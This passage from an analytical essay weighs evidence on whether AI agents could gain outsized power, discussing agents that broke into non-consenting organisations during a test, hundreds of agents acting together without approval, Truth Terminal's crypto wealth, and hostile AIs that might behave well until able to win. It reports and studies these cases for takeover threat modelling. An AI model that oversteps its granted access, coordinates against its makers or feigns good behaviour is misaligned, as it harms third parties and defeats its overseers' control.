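These incidents are the strongest evidence in the record for the view that network access is enough for an AI to gain outsized power. The agents got into organisations that had not agreed to take part, which their developers had not intended. But the developers had told them to break into computers, so the incidents are better evidence of skill than of ambition.

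Karnofsky's argument assumes that many copies of an AI would share an aim and act on it together. In the first incident, hundreds of agents did so without their makers' approval. However, they were all taking the same test, which gave them a common interest in how it was scored. It is also much easier for agents to share an aim for the length of a test than for years.

### How far up the scale

Nearly all the effects in this record are local, the lowest level on a scale whose highest level is a decisive strategic advantage. Some were large, and a few surprised the AIs' makers. Some agents broke into computers, but the investigators did not find that they were seeking money or lasting control.

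Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey set up on the social network X in 2024, has probably come closer to lasting wealth than any other AI. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after talking to it online. A stranger then created a joke cryptocurrency, the chatbot promoted it, and the currency's total value briefly exceeded a billion dollars. Admirers had sent the chatbot some of the coins, which made it a multimillionaire on paper.

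Truth Terminal used only human tools, started with almost nothing and had an outsized effect. But Ayrey approved its posts and controlled its wallet, and the chatbot could not legally own the money or stop Ayrey from spending it. The currency later lost more than 90% of its value. Many human promoters also made and lost fortunes in joke currencies at the time, so it is doubtful how much the chatbot's intelligence mattered.

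Agents have so far had only the authority that people lent them. The shopkeeper could set prices because Anthropic allowed it to, and Mollick ended his agent's business work with one message. These cases fit Patel's account of power but do not confirm it. None of these AIs was trying to keep its position, so the cases are not evidence of how hard it would be to dismiss an AI that resisted.

The experiments also tend to stop before an agent could reach the higher levels. Mollick halted the business when it was about to deal with real people, and researchers who study persuasion ask for pennies because it would be wrong to ask for more. These are good decisions, but they are partly why agents haven't kept money, so the lack of lasting wealth in the record is weaker evidence of their limits than it looks.

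### From present models to stronger ones

An AI agent's successes are better evidence of what later agents could do than its failures are. If a model can do something today, a stronger model can probably do it too, unless people improve their defences in the meantime. A failure may mean only that the model was too weak. In October 2025, AI agents failed at more than 97 per cent of freelance projects, but thirteen months later the figure was below 60 per cent. The 2025 shop's losses are just as poor a guide to how an agent would run a shop now.

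Not every ability grows that fast. In the 2025 experiments on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so added computing power alone would contribute roughly one point a year. Training methods can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Even these gains are far smaller than the sixteenfold rise on the Remote Labor Index, and a more persuasive model still can't influence people who won't start a conversation with it.

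On the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took professionals longer, although people often expect AIs to improve at short tasks before long ones. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. A stronger model might therefore master some long and difficult part of gaining power while still failing at an easy one, and a plan that needed every part would have to wait until the model could do them all.

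Some obstacles may not depend on the model's ability. The Dublin crowd believed the police because of their authority, and a better-written listing would not have changed that. A stronger AI might have anticipated the police announcement or published a false one first, but it would still have been competing with people the public already recognised and trusted.

The most useful next step would be to run an experiment like Mollick's. Researchers could give 100 agents and 100 people the same small sum, make them pay all their own costs for a year, record every hour of outside help and publish every result, including bankruptcies. If the agents did much better than the people, and newer models did better still, that would be good evidence against Patel's claim that the skills companies train into AI have little connection with power. If agents that could do nearly every project on the Remote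 Labor Index still couldn't keep customers or suppliers, that would be good evidence for his claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires evidence that unimagined strategies exist, which an agent could get rich without providing if it used ordinary methods. Investigators could look for this evidence in past break-ins by checking whether security teams had listed the agents' routes beforehand. Many unlisted routes would support the argument. If the agents had mostly used weaknesses that defenders knew about and hadn't fixed, the break-ins would instead be evidence of the agents' speed and persistence.

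Important evidence for Karnofsky's argument would be AI copies that earn more than they cost to run and that work together for months on something no employer asked for, even when their employers are rivals. The 700 agents are a small step in that direction. If millions of agents worked for competing companies for a long time and stayed loyal to them, that would be evidence against his argument. But he expects hostile AIs to behave well until they could win, so this evidence would be stronger if researchers could also read the agents' private messages.

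The Dublin listing lost its influence once it was contradicted, and researchers could test whether the same happens to an AI agent. The agent might recruit volunteers for a harmless project and work with them for several months. The researchers would then tell the volunteers that the agent had no authority to run the project and ask them to stop. The number who carried on would show how much of the agent's power didn't depend on people believing it had authority.
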